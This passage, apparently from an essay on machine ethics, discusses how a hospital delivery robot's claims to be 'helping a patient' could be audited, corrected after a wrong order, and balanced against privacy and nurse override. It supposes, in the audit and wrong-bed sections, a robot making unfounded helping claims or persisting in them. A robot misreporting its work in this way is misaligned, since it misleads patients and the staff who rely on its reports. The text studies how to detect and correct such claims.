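The rules provide a short answer at once and a fuller check later. A larger sample makes the auditor less likely to miss unfounded claims. If 2% of the robot's claims to be helping are unfounded, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of them (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). With a sample of 150, the chance falls to about 5% (0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05).

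The hospital would also have to revise its rules. Arnold and colleagues mention Marty, a grocery shop robot that drew complaints during the Covid-19 pandemic because it took up space that shoppers now needed to keep their distance. Chopra and Singh think that those affected should help set the norms and adapt them as results come in. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) add in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* that norms and values can drift apart as people join or leave. Most hospital patients leave within days, so the hospital might need a standing patients' group to speak for those who arrive next.

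Suppose a patient asks for a blanket, a nurse enters the order and the robot sets off. When a visitor asks what it is doing, the robot says that it is helping a patient on the ward by bringing a blanket. The patient is still cold when the robot arrives and takes the blanket gladly. The robot's statement was true, but this trip does not show that the statement depended on the order, because a robot that said the same thing on every trip would also have been right. The auditor should look at trips on which a nurse cancelled the order halfway. If the robot turned back and stopped saying that it was helping, its statements probably do depend on the orders.

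Suppose the nurse types the wrong bed number. The robot stops beside a man with a fever and says, "I'm helping you by bringing a blanket." He tells it that he is far too hot. The robot's explanation was faithful, since it reported the order that had brought it there, but the robot was not helping him by the hospital's public criterion. It should withdraw the claim and say, "I have an order for a blanket for this bed. I'll ask a nurse to check it." If it keeps saying that it is helping, the robot's design is at fault as well as the order.

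The log would show the wrong bed number, and the director of nursing would still have to explain the error to the man if he asked. Having to explain it doesn't mean she deserves blame. Chopra and Singh discuss a lender whose algorithm turns out to reject creditworthy black applicants, although the company neither knew that it would nor was negligent. In their example, a regulator calls the company to account and then clears it of wrongdoing. The director might also be blameless, but she can find out whether the order form makes bed numbers easy to mistype, and have someone change it.

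The hardest case is a conflict between two patients. The robot is taking insulin to a man who needs it before lunch when it passes a woman waiting for a painkiller that it is also carrying. She asks why it isn't stopping. "I'm helping another patient" would be true, and the order would support it. But she is complaining, and the sentence could make her feel selfish for being in pain. Under the hospital's rules, the robot should say something like "I'm delivering another patient's medicine first. Yours should arrive in ten minutes. I'm calling a nurse, who can change that." It cannot tell her why the man's medicine is urgent without revealing something about his health. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that transparency can conflict with privacy in this way.

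Doctors and nurses have to decide which patient should come first, because rules about what the robot may say do not settle that. A nurse also has to be able to override those priorities, because the robot cannot tell how much pain the woman is in. If the nurse finds her in agony and sends the robot back to her, it can truthfully say that it is helping her. The man needs to hear that his insulin will be ten minutes late, preferably before he starts his lunch.
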